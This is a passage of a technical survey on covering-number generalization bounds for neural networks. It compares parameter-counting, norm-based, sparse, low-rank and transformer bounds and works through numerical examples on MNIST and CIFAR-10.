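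Ou and Bölcskei state the consequence in a form that separates two sources of error. Let a be the root-mean-square error of the best network in the set. If training finds the network with the lowest squared error on the sample, its expected squared distance from the target is at most a constant times

a² + (log N(a²) + 1) / n

where N(a²) is the covering number of the set of networks at radius a². A larger network reduces the first term and increases the second.

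Now suppose that the target has k inputs between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant 1. Divide the k-dimensional cube of inputs into d small cubes with sides of length d^(−1/k). The target hardly varies within a small cube, so storing one number per cube approximates it to within an error of order d^(−1/k), and suitable networks with about d parameters do as well. The metric entropy is about d, up to logarithms. The total error is then of order

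d^(−2/k) + d/n

The two terms are equal when d = n^(k/(k+2)), and the squared error is then of order n^(−2/(k+2)). Here are the values for a million examples, without constants and logarithms.

| Inputs k | Parameters | Squared error | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 times |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 64 times |
| 100 | 763,000 | 0.76 | 2 × 10¹⁵ times |

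No method can improve on this rate for all Lipschitz targets. Ou and Bölcskei derive the limit for one input from a theorem of Yang and Barron. Under that theorem, the best possible squared error κ² satisfies κ² = log P(κ)/n up to constants, where P(κ) is the packing number of the set of possible targets. For Lipschitz functions of k inputs, log P(κ) is of order κ^(−k), and solving the equation gives n^(−2/(k+2)) again. The last row of the table therefore shows how hard it is to learn an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 100 inputs, and a better proof could not remove this difficulty. In every row, the network has fewer parameters than there are examples, unlike many networks used in practice.

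Logarithmic factors can still matter in such results. For Lipschitz functions of one input, the best earlier bound for deep ReLU networks was n^(−2/3) multiplied by (log n)⁶. With a million examples, that factor is about 7 million and makes the bound useless. Ou and Bölcskei removed it by using networks of fixed width whose depth D grows like n^(1/6). These networks approximate the target to within an error of order 1/D², with all weights between −1 and 1. Because the weights are bounded, rounding them gives a cover, whereas the earlier proof needed arbitrarily large weights and had to rely on VC dimension. Such a network has only about D parameters, but each must be rounded to about D binary places, so the metric entropy is of order D², or n^(1/3). For a million examples, this equals the entropy of 100 parameters at fixed precision. The metric entropy, not the number of parameters, is therefore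 what must be balanced against the amount of data. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified and assumes that training finds the best fit.

The ReLU networks in this result become deeper as the data grow. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that seven layers are enough for any amount of data if the activation function is smooth, like the GELU and SiLU functions in many language models. For targets with k inputs and s bounded derivatives, the squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+k))·log n, which is the best possible rate apart from the logarithm. With ten inputs and s = 10, the exponent is −2/3, the same as for a Lipschitz function of a single input. Several earlier results limited the number of non-zero weights, which is impractical to impose in training. This paper limits only the size of the weights. For one input, s = 1 and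 a million examples, the limit is of order 10²⁰. The covering bound still works with such a large limit because it depends on the logarithm of the weights.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks of fixed depth D with one input, the approximation rate does not improve as the target's smoothness s increases beyond D − 1. This result concerns how well the best network can fit the target, and they have no matching lower bound for learning from data. When they trained two-layer networks on a smooth target, the error fell faster with sample size for the smooth activations tanh and GELU than for ReLU. Part of that difference may come from how easily the networks train.

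## Covers whose size depends on weight norms instead of the number of parameters

Most of the bounds so far are parameter-counting bounds, which grow with the number of parameters d and only logarithmically with the size of the weights. They are usually vacuous for networks with more parameters than training examples. A norm-based bound grows with norms of the weights and at most logarithmically with d, so it can stay small when d is large. It uses a cover in which two models are close if their outputs on the training inputs are close. With this distance, a ball in a million dimensions can have a small cover.

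### Distance measured on the training inputs

Suppose a linear model's parameter vector θ has length at most 10, and the training inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Then the squares of the outputs θ·x add up to at most 100, so at most 10,000 inputs can have an output of 0.1 or more in absolute value. On all other training inputs, the model's output is within 0.1 of zero, however many parameters it has. More generally, if θ has length at most R and the perpendicular inputs have length b, at most R²b²/r² inputs can have an output of r or more in absolute value.

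This is consistent with the volume argument, which proves that a cover of the ball needs at least (R/r)ᵈ points when distance is measured between parameter vectors. The argument also applies if distance means the largest difference in output over all inputs of length b, because this is b times the distance between the parameters. Differences on n particular inputs can be much smaller, so a cover for those inputs can need fewer points.

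A cover of this kind depends on the training inputs, so the proof has to go through Rademacher complexity.

### Maurey's sampling lemma

The cover comes from a lemma about averages. Gilles Pisier published it in 1980 and credited it to unpublished work by Bernard Maurey.

Suppose that a point u is a weighted average of N corners v₁, …, v_N, where the weights αⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, and that no corner is longer than a. Draw k corners independently, choosing vⱼ with probability αⱼ each time, and let ū be their plain average. Each draw has mean u. Because the draws are independent, the cross terms in the squared error have mean zero, and

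average of ‖ū − u‖² = (average of ‖v‖² − ‖u‖²) / k ≤ a²/k

At least one outcome of the draws has an error no larger than the average error, so there are k corners, possibly with repetitions, whose plain average lies within a/√k of u. For corners of length 1 and accuracy r, k = ⌈1/r²⌉ draws are enough. Whatever the dimension of the space, there are at most Nᵏ such averages, and together they cover every weighted average of the corners.

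For the ℓ1 ball, this gives Vershynin's bound of (2d)ᵏ points. The Euclidean ball has no corners, but the lemma still applies if we cover the outputs instead of the parameters.

### A cover for linear models

Tong Zhang used the lemma in 2002 to cover linear models. Write the outputs on the n training inputs as one list, (θ·x₁, …, θ·xₙ). This list is a combination of d columns, where column j contains the j-th coordinate of every input and has coefficient θⱼ. If cⱼ is the length of column j, the squares of the cⱼ add up to the total squared length of the inputs, which is at most nb². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

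|θ₁|·c₁ + … + |θ_d|·c_d ≤ R · b√n

If we rescale every column to length Rb√n and include its negative, we get 2d corners, and the inequality says that every list of outputs is a weighted average of them. (If the weights add up to less than 1, we can divide the remainder equally between a corner and its negative.) By Maurey's lemma, some average of k corners is within Rb√n/√k of the list, which is a root-mean-square difference of at most Rb/√k per example. Setting k to (Rb/r)², rounded up, gives

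log N(r) ≤ ⌈(Rb/r)²⌉ · log(2d)

We can avoid even the logarithm of d. If d is larger than n, we can rotate the axes so that all the inputs lie in the first n coordinates, and 2n then replaces 2d.

The parameter-counting bound for the same models is d·log(3Rb/r). Without the logarithms, the two bounds are equal at d = R²b²/r², which is 10,000 when Rb = 10 and r = 0.1. With the logarithms, they cross at about 18,000 parameters:

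| Parameters d | Parameter-counting bound on log N(r) | Norm-based bound on log N(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,700 | 76,000 |
| 10,000 | 57,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 145,000 |
| 1 billion | 5.7 billion | 214,000 |

As with the ℓ1 ball, the saving shrinks quickly as the cover gets finer. At r = 0.01, the crossover is above a million parameters.

Inserting this cover into Dudley's entropy integral gives a gap of order Rb/√n, up to logarithms, for a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of output. The number of examples needed is then of order R²b²/ε² instead of d/ε². For a linear model, we can also bound the Rademacher complexity directly by Rb/√n, without logarithms. The cover is more useful for deep networks, because covers of single layers combine into a cover of the whole network.

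### From one layer to a whole network

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, carried out this combination. A layer with w inputs and w units is a linear map with w outputs, so a corner now specifies an input coordinate, a unit and a sign, which makes 2w² corners. The role of R passes to the sum of the lengths of the units' weight vectors, known as the (2,1) norm. If this sum is at most a and the inputs to the layer have length at most b, then

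log N(r) ≤ ⌈(ab/r)²⌉ · log(2w²)

One could use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, but this would add an extra factor of the width.

In a deep network, the inputs to the second layer depend on the weights of the first. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build a separate grid for the second layer for each grid point of the first, using the approximate outputs of the first layer as its inputs. They continue in this way to the last layer. The numbers of grid points multiply, so their logarithms add up. Let sᵢ be the largest allowed spectral norm of layer i, and rᵢ the radius of its grid. As in Long and Sedghi's calculation of K, the later layers can magnify the error rᵢ by the product of their spectral norms. The earlier layers can lengthen the inputs to layer i by the product of theirs, which makes that layer's grid larger. The size of each grid thus depends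 on the spectral norms of all the other layers. If aᵢ is the limit on layer i's (2,1) norm, the best way to divide the total error r is in proportion to (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and the result is

log N(r) ≤ (b²/r²) · (s₁·…·s_D)² · [ (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_D/s_D)^(2/3) ]³ · log(2w²)

Combining this with the ramp loss and the entropy integral gives the final theorem. With high probability, every network's error rate is at most the fraction of training examples with a margin of γ or less, plus a term of order

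(b / (γ√n)) · (product of the spectral norms) · [ sum of (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

up to logarithms. With more than two classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Earlier multiclass bounds treated the scores one at a time and contained the square root of the number of classes. Covering all the scores together removes this factor.

In the theorem, aᵢ can measure the distance of the weights from any reference matrix fixed before seeing the data, instead of the size of the weights themselves. The reference matrix can be the initial weights, for example, or the identity matrix for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input. The spectral norms are still those of the full weight matrices.

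The bound must divide the margin by the spectral norms. According to *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a bound that used only the depth, the width and the unadjusted margin would be invalid. Scaling up the last layer does not improve the theorem's bound, because that layer's spectral norm grows by the same factor as the margins.

### What the product does with depth

A common way to initialise ReLU networks draws every weight at random with variance 2/w, where w is the layer width. This keeps a typical signal at about the same length from layer to layer. But the spectral norm is the most a layer can stretch any signal, and for a wide layer initialised this way it is about 2.8. The product of these norms over ten layers is about 33,000. The number of examples required by the norm-based bound grows with the square of this product, which is about a billion. Over 50 layers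 the product is about 4 × 10²². A parameter-counting bound contains only the logarithm of the product, which adds about 10 per parameter for ten layers and 52 for 50.

The bound can be large even when the product of the spectral norms is 1. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves the length of every vector, then each spectral norm is 1 and each (2,1) norm is w, so the bracket in the covering bound is D³w². This is D² times the number of parameters, d = Dw², so a bound based on the parameter count would be smaller. The norm-based bound is smaller if the matrices are close to their references or have most of their strength in a few directions. For example, if the matrices have rank one and spectral norm 1, the bracket is at most D³w. A network with five layers of width 1,000 has 5 million parameters, and its bracket is 125 million for orthogonal matrices but at most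 125,000 for these rank-one matrices.

Other norm-based bounds, obtained by removing one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity, contain a product of Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, point out that the Frobenius product is worse. If every matrix has rank k and all its non-zero singular values equal 1, the bounds that contain it require on the order of kᴰ examples for D layers. With rank 5 and ten layers, kᴰ is about 9.8 million, while the product of spectral norms is 1.

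Researchers disagree about how far the product is a real obstacle. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the only restriction on a set of ReLU networks is a limit on the product, the Rademacher complexity of their outputs is at least proportional to that limit. They have no such lower bound for the other factor. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, reply that lower bounds of this type reflect the scale of the output more than the variety of functions in the set. These lower bounds do not cover capped losses or spectral norms that stay near 1. Parameter-counting bounds support this objection, because for capped losses they contain only the logarithm of the product.

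The spectral complexity does at least depend on the task. Bartlett and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and with random labels. The margins were similar, but when divided by the spectral complexity, they were smaller for the random labels.

### A few large weights and many small ones

A trained layer may contain both a small number of large weights and a large number of tiny ones. Nong and Ledent split its weight matrix at a threshold τ into a matrix of large entries and a matrix of small entries. They cover the first by counting parameters, which works well when there are few large weights, and the second with a norm-based cover, which works well when there are many tiny ones.

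They measure sparsity by the sum S of |weight|ᵖ over all weights in the layer, for some p between 0 and 1. As p approaches 0, S approaches the number of non-zero weights. At p = 1, it is the ℓ1 norm. At most S/τᵖ weights can be as large as τ, since each of them contributes at least τᵖ to the sum. The small entries of a w × w matrix are below τ, so their Frobenius norm is at most τw. The two covers together give

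log N(r) ≤ [ S/τᵖ + 144·(τwb/r)² ] · (logarithmic factor)

The constant is large partly because r now limits the difference in every output on every training example, not just the root-mean-square difference. Lowering the threshold increases the first term and reduces the second, and at the best threshold their sum is of order S^(2/(p+2)) · (wb/r)^(2p/(p+2)).

Suppose a layer has 1,000 × 1,000 weights and the square roots of their absolute values add up to at most 1,000, so p = 1/2. This allows 1,000 weights of size 1, or 100,000 weights of size 0.0001. With b = 1 and r = 0.1, the best threshold is about 0.0008. At most 36,000 weights are above it, and the smaller weights add about 9,000, so the bracket is about 45,000 instead of a million. The logarithmic factor, which is about 33 for a spectral norm of at most 1 and a million examples, offsets part of this reduction. The bound on log N(r)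 is therefore 1.5 million, compared with 6.9 million from plain parameter counting.

In a deep network, the same calculation puts a small exponent on the product of spectral norms. If every layer uses the same p, the product and the margin appear in the bound on the gap with the power p/(p + 2). At p = 1/2 this is the fifth root, which turns the product of 33,000 into 8. As p goes to 0, the product disappears except for its logarithm, and the gap is of order

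√( D · (number of non-zero weights) / n )

The bound for exactly sparse networks also has a direct proof. A union bound over the possible positions of h non-zero weights among d adds at most h·log(ed/h) to the logarithm of the cover's size. If 1% of the weights are non-zero, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of about 100, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Nong and Ledent's theorem holds for all values of p at once, with a separate p for each layer, so we can look at the trained weights and choose the values that give the smallest bound. A further union bound justifies this, as it does when the radius isn't known in advance.

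A refinement replaces part of the product with measurements. The worst-case length of the vector entering a layer is b times the product of all earlier spectral norms, but the actual length on the training data is often much smaller. Nong and Ledent change the loss so that it also rises when these vectors are too long, which lets them use the measured lengths and keep only the spectral norms of later layers. This raised the best values of p for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, because the norm-based part of the bound was smaller. The bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks.

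### Matrices that are nearly of low rank

A matrix can have low rank even if few of its entries are small. Ledent and colleagues split each matrix by the size of its singular values. The part with the large singular values has low rank, so counting its parameters gives a small cover, and the remainder has a small norm. The sum of the p-th powers of the singular values then measures the matrix's complexity, and it approaches the rank as p goes to 0.

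One reason to expect low rank comes from weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights that is common in training. Ledent and colleagues cite a theorem about linear networks, which have no activation functions and therefore compute a single matrix A. Among all ways to write A as a product of D matrices, the smallest total of squared weights is

D · ( σ₁^(2/D) + σ₂^(2/D) + … )

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of A. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds 1% as much to the penalty as a singular value of 1. With ten layers it adds 40% as much, so it matters more whether a singular value is zero than how large it is. In some circumstances, related results hold for networks with activation functions.

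For networks of depth D and width w whose matrices have rank k, the bound requires on the order of w·k·D² examples, up to logarithmic factors. With five layers of width 1,000 and rank 5, that expression is 125,000, while the parameter-counting expression, D·d, is 25 million.

Neither form of sparsity implies the other. A 1,000 × 1,000 diagonal matrix can have full rank, so the low-rank bound is no better than counting all million entries, although only 1,000 of them are non-zero. A rank-one matrix with no zero entries has low rank but isn't sparse in its entries. Nong and Ledent use these examples to compare the bounds, and suggest combining both structures in future work.

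### Transformers

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of T tokens, such as words or parts of words. Each layer computes attention weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1, and uses them to average information from all the tokens. If each token's vector has an error of at most r, so does the weighted average, however long the sequence is. The cover can therefore use the largest error over all tokens as its distance, and the resulting bound need depend only logarithmically on T.

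*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) compares its covers with two earlier norm-based results. Edelman and colleagues (2022) limited the (2,1) norms of the weight matrices and obtained a bound that depends explicitly on the width and sequence length only through logarithms. Trauger and Tewari (2024) removed the sequence length from the bound by limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Both bounds contain a factor Cᴰ, where C is the most one layer can magnify an error.

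Sakai and Imaizumi instead split the singular values of each matrix, as Ledent and colleagues do. To compare the three bounds on the gap, they state all of them under the same restrictions, with every spectral norm below a fixed constant. The table gives the leading factor of each bound, omitting logarithms and the factor 1/√n.

| Restriction on each w × w matrix | Sakai and Imaizumi | Edelman and colleagues | Trauger and Tewari |
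|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm at most F | √F · C^(D/2) · D · w^(3/4) | F · Cᴰ · D^(3/2) · √w | F · Cᴰ · D^(3/2) · w |
| Rank at most k | √(kDw) | Cᴰ · D^(3/2) · √(kw) | Cᴰ · D^(3/2) · w√k |
| Spectral norm only | w√D | Cᴰ · D^(3/2) · w | Cᴰ · D^(3/2) · w^(3/2) |

For 12 layers of width 1,000 and rank 64, the factor is 876 for Sakai and Imaizumi. For Edelman and colleagues, it is about 10,500 if C = 1 and 43 million if C = 2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older bounds because the conversion assumes the least favourable matrix with the given rank or Frobenius norm, and a trained matrix may have a much smaller (2,1) norm. The comparison also omits logarithms, which matter because a rank-based cover normally contains the logarithm of Cᴰ. This logarithm grows in proportion to D and would add another factor of D to the number of examples, as in the bound of Ledent and colleagues.

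In the last row, the square of w√D is Dw², a third of the number of parameters in these transformers' layers. When only the spectral norm is restricted, the improvement over the older bounds therefore comes from returning to parameter counting. The same choice seems best for trained weights. Sakai and Imaizumi computed the leading factors for the BERT Miniatures, a family of small published language models, and p = 0 was best for every matrix in every model. This is partly because the attention matrices in these models have rank at most 64 by design, but p = 0 was also best for the other matrices, whose singular values decay more slowly. The theorem covers a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no residual connections.

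### Covering the functions by piecewise polynomials

If networks have few inputs and compute smooth functions, we can ignore their parameters and cover the functions directly. *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* (Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer, 2026) does this for networks with the logistic activation function 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the k inputs lie between −1 and 1 and each unit receives at most m connections from the previous layer. Suppose also that the weights on the inputs are at most A in absolute value, the weights between hidden layers at most B, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most C. All derivatives of the logistic function are bounded, so by the chain rule the network's partial derivatives of any order t are bounded too. This bound does not depend on the width, because each unit has at most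 m connections and C limits the sum of the output weights' absolute values.

The next step is to divide the cube of inputs into small cubes and replace the network on each with its Taylor polynomial of degree t − 1. If the small cubes are fine enough, the error is at most r/2. The piecewise polynomials on this fixed division form a linear space, and a cover of that space at radius r/2 is a cover of all the networks at radius r. Up to a constant and a factor of order log(1/r), the logarithm of its size is at most

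(4ek)ᵏ · 2^(Dk) · (m + t)^(3Dk) · (A·B^(D−1))ᵏ · (C/r)^(k/t)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. The network can have any number of units per layer, but the number of inputs and the depth appear in the exponents, so the bound is enormous except in the smallest cases. In one simulation, Kohler and colleagues used a single input, four hidden layers of 2,000 units, eight connections per unit, A = 1,000 and B = 20. With C = 1 and r = 0.1, the expression is about 4 × 10²¹ even for the t that minimizes it. After pruning, the network has about 60,000 parameters, so a cover based on the parameter count would be far smaller.

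The bound is meant for the limit of large n. If t grows like log n, the factor (C/r)^(k/t) stays bounded and (m + t)^(3Dk) is only a power of log n, which leaves Aᵏ as the main factor. For Lipschitz targets, Kohler and colleagues let A grow like n^(1/(k+2)), apart from a logarithm, so Aᵏ grows like n^(k/(k+2)). The number of parameters that balances the two sources of error in regression grows at the same rate, and the squared error again falls like n^(−2/(k+2)), up to logarithms. Their theorem applies to the network that gradient descent produces, whereas the regression results of Ou and Bölcskei assume that training finds the best fit.

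The proof requires extremely wide networks because some of the randomly initialised units must already be close to those needed for a good approximation. For a Lipschitz target with one input and a network with one hidden layer, the width has to grow faster than n²⁶. In the simulations, 2,000 units per layer were enough. With 100 noisy examples, the median squared error was 0.0086, compared with 0.0076 for a smoothing spline, a standard curve-fitting method.

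## How large the bounds are for trained networks

The MNIST dataset contains 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. A small network for classifying them might have three hidden layers of 250 units and ten outputs, one for each digit. It would have 784 × 250 + 250 × 250 + 250 × 250 + 250 × 10 = 323,500 weights, ignoring biases.

The bound stops being vacuous when it guarantees a gap below 1, so we can set ε = 1 in the sample-size formula of the covering theorem. With RK = 10⁶, an illustrative value, the formula gives

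n ≥ 2 · 323,500 · log(12 · 10⁶) ≈ 10.5 million

This is about 175 times the size of MNIST. Reducing RK a thousandfold lowers the figure only to 6.1 million, because R and K appear inside the logarithm. The next table also includes the best choice of cover radius, which needs fewer examples than the equal split.

| RK | Examples needed, equal split | Examples needed, best cover radius |
|---|---|---|
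| 1 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| 1,000 | 6.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 10⁶ | 10.5 million | 3.3 million |
| 10¹² | 19.5 million | 5.6 million |

The last row is close to what the worst-case calculation gives. If every weight lies between −1 and 1, the layer-by-layer formula gives K ≈ 1.5 × 10¹² for this network. The first row is roughly the best that any improvement in K could achieve. The loss changes by at most RK between the centre of the ball and any other point in it. An untrained network at the centre gets about 90% of the digits wrong, and the ball must also contain a network with a loss near zero, so RK must be at least about 0.9.

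With 60,000 examples, RK = 10⁶ and the best cover radius, the bound on the gap is 7.0. For the bound to stay below 1 with the same RK, a network with one hidden layer could have at most seven hidden units. Even if every weight of the original network could take only two values, there would be 2³²³⁵⁰⁰ possible networks, and the finite-class bound would need 112,000 examples to fall to 1. For comparison, by Hoeffding's inequality, MNIST's separate test set of 10,000 images determines a trained network's error rate to within 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

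### The sample size at which a bound becomes informative

In 2022, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani compared five covering bounds, using this 323,500-weight network as the baseline. Vacuous bounds are awkward to compare because a bound of 50 is as useless as one of 5,000, so they calculated how many examples each bound would need for the sum of the training loss and the bound on the gap to fall to 1. They treated the training set as if it contained several copies of every image, which increases n without changing the training loss or the weights.

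The networks had a smooth, bounded activation function and were trained on 59,000 images. The ramp loss was measured with a margin of 0.1. Besides the baseline, the experiments included networks with two to five hidden layers of 250 units each, and networks with three hidden layers and widths from 64 to 1,500.

Bounds based on network size required fewer examples than bounds based on weight norms. In the norm-based spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, the product of norms contributed a factor of about 10⁹ to the logarithm of the cover's size for the network of width 1,500, and the cover radius contributed another factor of 40,000. Their product, 4 × 10¹³, is about seven million times the number of weights. (The paper gives this network about 5 × 10⁹ parameters, but its layer widths imply 5.7 million.) An older norm-based bound required the most examples. For a network with four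 layers of weights, it includes a factor of (2s)²⁰, where s is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit. A sum of about 220 is enough to produce the factor of 10⁵³ that the paper reports.

The size-based bounds were smaller in this comparison, but they were still large. One of them uses the pseudo-dimension, a version of the VC dimension for real-valued outputs. For these networks, the available bound on the pseudo-dimension is roughly the square of the number of weights times the number of units. That is about 6 × 10¹⁶ for the baseline network, and the resulting covering bound applies only if n is larger than this.

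The best of the five was their own bound for networks with Gaussian noise between the layers. They report that noise with a standard deviation σ of 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough to make it tighter than the others. Less noise makes the cover larger, because each weight after the first layer adds −2·log σ to the logarithm of the cover's size. This term is about 1,105 for σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰ but only 3.2 for σ = 0.2, which hardly changed the networks' accuracy. With σ = 0.2 and a cover radius of 0.1, their formula gives a logarithm of about 8.7 million for the baseline network, or 145 per MNIST training image.

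Part of the new bound's advantage comes from covering all ten output scores at once, not from noise. Three of the competing bounds were designed for a single output, so Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani had to apply them to each score separately, which makes the logarithm of the cover's size about ten times larger. A version of the Lipschitz argument that covers the ten scores together would come closer to the new bound.

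### What happens as networks get larger

A bound that is far too large can still show what affects generalisation. If it rises and falls with the actual generalisation gap, it may depend on the right quantities and only have too large a constant. A better constant can't fix a bound that rises when the gap falls.

Long and Sedghi tested how the gap between test error and training error depends on the number of parameters, d. They trained ten-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, increasing d by adding channels to every layer. For each size they tried several learning rates and three batch sizes (the number of examples used in each training step), and averaged the results over five random initialisations. The gap stayed almost flat as d increased.

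For a fixed distance β from the initial weights, the bound grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters, so quadrupling d doubles the bound. The paper suggests that this is compatible with a generalization gap that stays flat as networks get larger, because β tends to fall. In its experiments, the median distance did fall, and the gap increased with the product d·β. When β is at least 5, the main term of the bound is √(d·(β + log λ)/n), where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and n is the number of training examples. To keep this term constant, β would have to fall at least as fast as 1/d. When β is below 5, the bound instead has the term β·λ·√(d/n), and a fall like 1/√d is enough.

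The theorem doesn't specify its constant, so the experiment compares trends rather than sizes. Even with a constant of 1, the main term is 6.1 for the earlier example of a ten-layer network with 368,640 weights, β = 5 and λ = 1, using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

Newer bounds reduce the dependence on d by using structure in the trained weights. In November 2026, Nong and Ledent compared two of them with a standard parameter-counting bound on CIFAR-10, for networks with three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones. The fully connected layers had widths from 400 to 1,000, and a penalty on the square roots of the absolute weights pushed many weights towards zero. Nong and Ledent's bound for sparse weights and the bound of Ledent and colleagues for low-rank matrices were both much smaller than the parameter-counting bound. The sparse-weight bound also depended less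 on the width of the network.

The comparison omits the logarithmic factors in all three bounds, so it shows only their relative sizes. The parameter-counting expression is √(D·d/n) for a network with D layers and d weights trained on n images. At width 1,000, the square matrices between the fully connected layers alone contain 3 million weights, so with eight layers and 50,000 images the expression is at least 22. At width 400 it is at least 8.8. In the bound for exactly sparse networks, the number of non-zero weights replaces d. An eight-layer network must then have fewer than 6,250 non-zero weights, or about 0.2% of the 3 million, for the expression to be below 1.

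The same formulas apply to the 323,500-weight MNIST network. The table gives the leading expression for each bound with n = 60,000, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Trained weight matrices | Leading expression |
|---|---|
| No structure (parameter counting) | 4.6 |
| 10% of weights non-zero | 1.5 |
| Rank 10 in every layer | 1.2 |
| Rank 5 in every layer | 0.87 |
| 1% of weights non-zero | 0.46 |

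Sparse or low-rank weights would thus reduce the bound by a factor of between three and ten. The bound would then be nearly informative, but a logarithmic factor of just 5 under the square root raises every row above 1 again. The constants matter even more. In the complete version of Nong and Ledent's theorem for approximately sparse convolutional networks, the main term begins with 1,296/√n. This factor is 5.8 for 50,000 images, before accounting for any property of the network, and reducing it to 1 would take about 1.7 million images.

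The networks in this experiment were also trained with a sparsity penalty. A network trained without it may have few weights close enough to zero to tighten the bound.

### What happens as the dataset grows

A useful bound should fall as more training data reduces a network's error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that norm-based bounds can instead increase with the size of the training set.

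Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes n, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so they could use γ = 10 in the bounds for every n while keeping the term for training images with smaller margins at or below 0.01. They then calculated the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues, ignoring logarithmic factors.

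As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), while both bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error by 63% and made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large.

Both bounds increased with the number of training examples n because the weights moved further when there were more examples to fit. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance from the initial weights grew at least like n^0.4, so the numerators of the bounds grew faster than the √n in their denominators. This is consistent with the theorems. The bounds fall like 1/√n for a fixed network, but each larger dataset produces a different network with larger norms.

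The result depends on how the networks are trained, as the next table shows. It lists the factors by which the test error and the bounds change with ten times as much data, calculated from the reported exponents.

| Network and training | Test error | Norm-based bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024, one example per update | × 0.37 | × 4.8 |
| Width 1,024, 32 examples per update | × 0.36 | × 0.59 |
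| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | × 0.45 | × 0.86 |

With 32 examples per update, the bounds decrease as the training set grows, but much more slowly than the test error. Halving the bounds takes about 20 times as much data, while halving the test error takes about five times as much. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches slightly reduced the test error but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100.

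Nagarajan and Kolter checked several other explanations. The bounds also rose with n at widths of 128 and 2,000. The margin of 10 might have been too small for large datasets, so they tried the median margin on the training set, which grows with n. The bounds still rose like n^0.48, and this choice counts half of the training images as errors. They also tested whether the cross-entropy loss had caused the growth, since training can keep reducing it by making the weights larger. With a squared loss, which can't be reduced indefinitely in this way, the distance from the initial weights and the product of spectral norms still increased with n.

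These measurements also cast doubt on the sample sizes that Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani calculated for the norm-based bounds. Copying the training images increases n without changing the norms, but adding new images would change them. If the norms grew as they did in the single-example experiments, no amount of data would make those bounds informative.

Parameter-counting bounds don't have this problem, because the norms appear only inside a logarithm. Suppose that ten times as much data makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger. For the MNIST network with RK = 10⁶, this increases the logarithm of the cover's size by about 13%, while n increases tenfold, so the bound still falls by about two thirds. Parameter-counting bounds are much too large for these networks, but they correctly decrease as n grows. They don't match the effect of width, because they grow like √d as the network gets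 wider while the gap stays nearly flat.

The sparse bound of Nong and Ledent may avoid most of the growth with n as well. With sparsity measured at p = 1/2, the bound contains only the fifth root of the product of spectral norms. If the product grows in proportion to n, this factor grows like n^0.2, and after division by √n the bound falls like n^(−0.3). This assumes that the weights' sparsity doesn't change as the dataset grows. Their experiment varied the network's width, not the amount of data, so it doesn't test this prediction.

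Training on different samples does not always end in the same small region, which would have allowed norm-based bounds to use a small ball around a better centre than the initial weights. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from identical initial weights on two independent samples and found that the distance between the resulting weights grew with n, as the distance from initialisation does. Even when they trained twice on the same images in a different order, the distance between the two sets of weights grew about as fast as the distance from initialisation.

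Yet these distant networks performed almost identically. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the test error stayed the same along the straight line from the weights learned on one sample to those learned on the other. A ball large enough to contain both networks needs a large cover, although the difference between them has no visible effect on the error rate. Nagarajan and Kolter conclude that uniform convergence itself is at fault, and they construct examples in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous.

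## Whether a better cover could remove the looseness

If uniform convergence itself causes the looseness, as Nagarajan and Kolter conclude, then no cover can remove it, however few points the cover has. A simpler explanation would be that the grids have more points than they need. They place a point near every parameter setting, but a guarantee needs only a point near every loss function, and many settings give the same function.

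### Settings that duplicate one another

The units in a hidden layer of 1,000 can be ordered in 1000! ways without changing the output, so a grid may contain up to 1000! copies of the same function. Keeping one copy of each function would reduce the logarithm of the grid's size by at most log(1000!), or about 5,900. If the layer also has 1,000 inputs, it has a million weights, and the logarithm of the covering number for a ball of that dimension is at least 2.3 million at r = R/10, so the reduction is at most about 0.26%.

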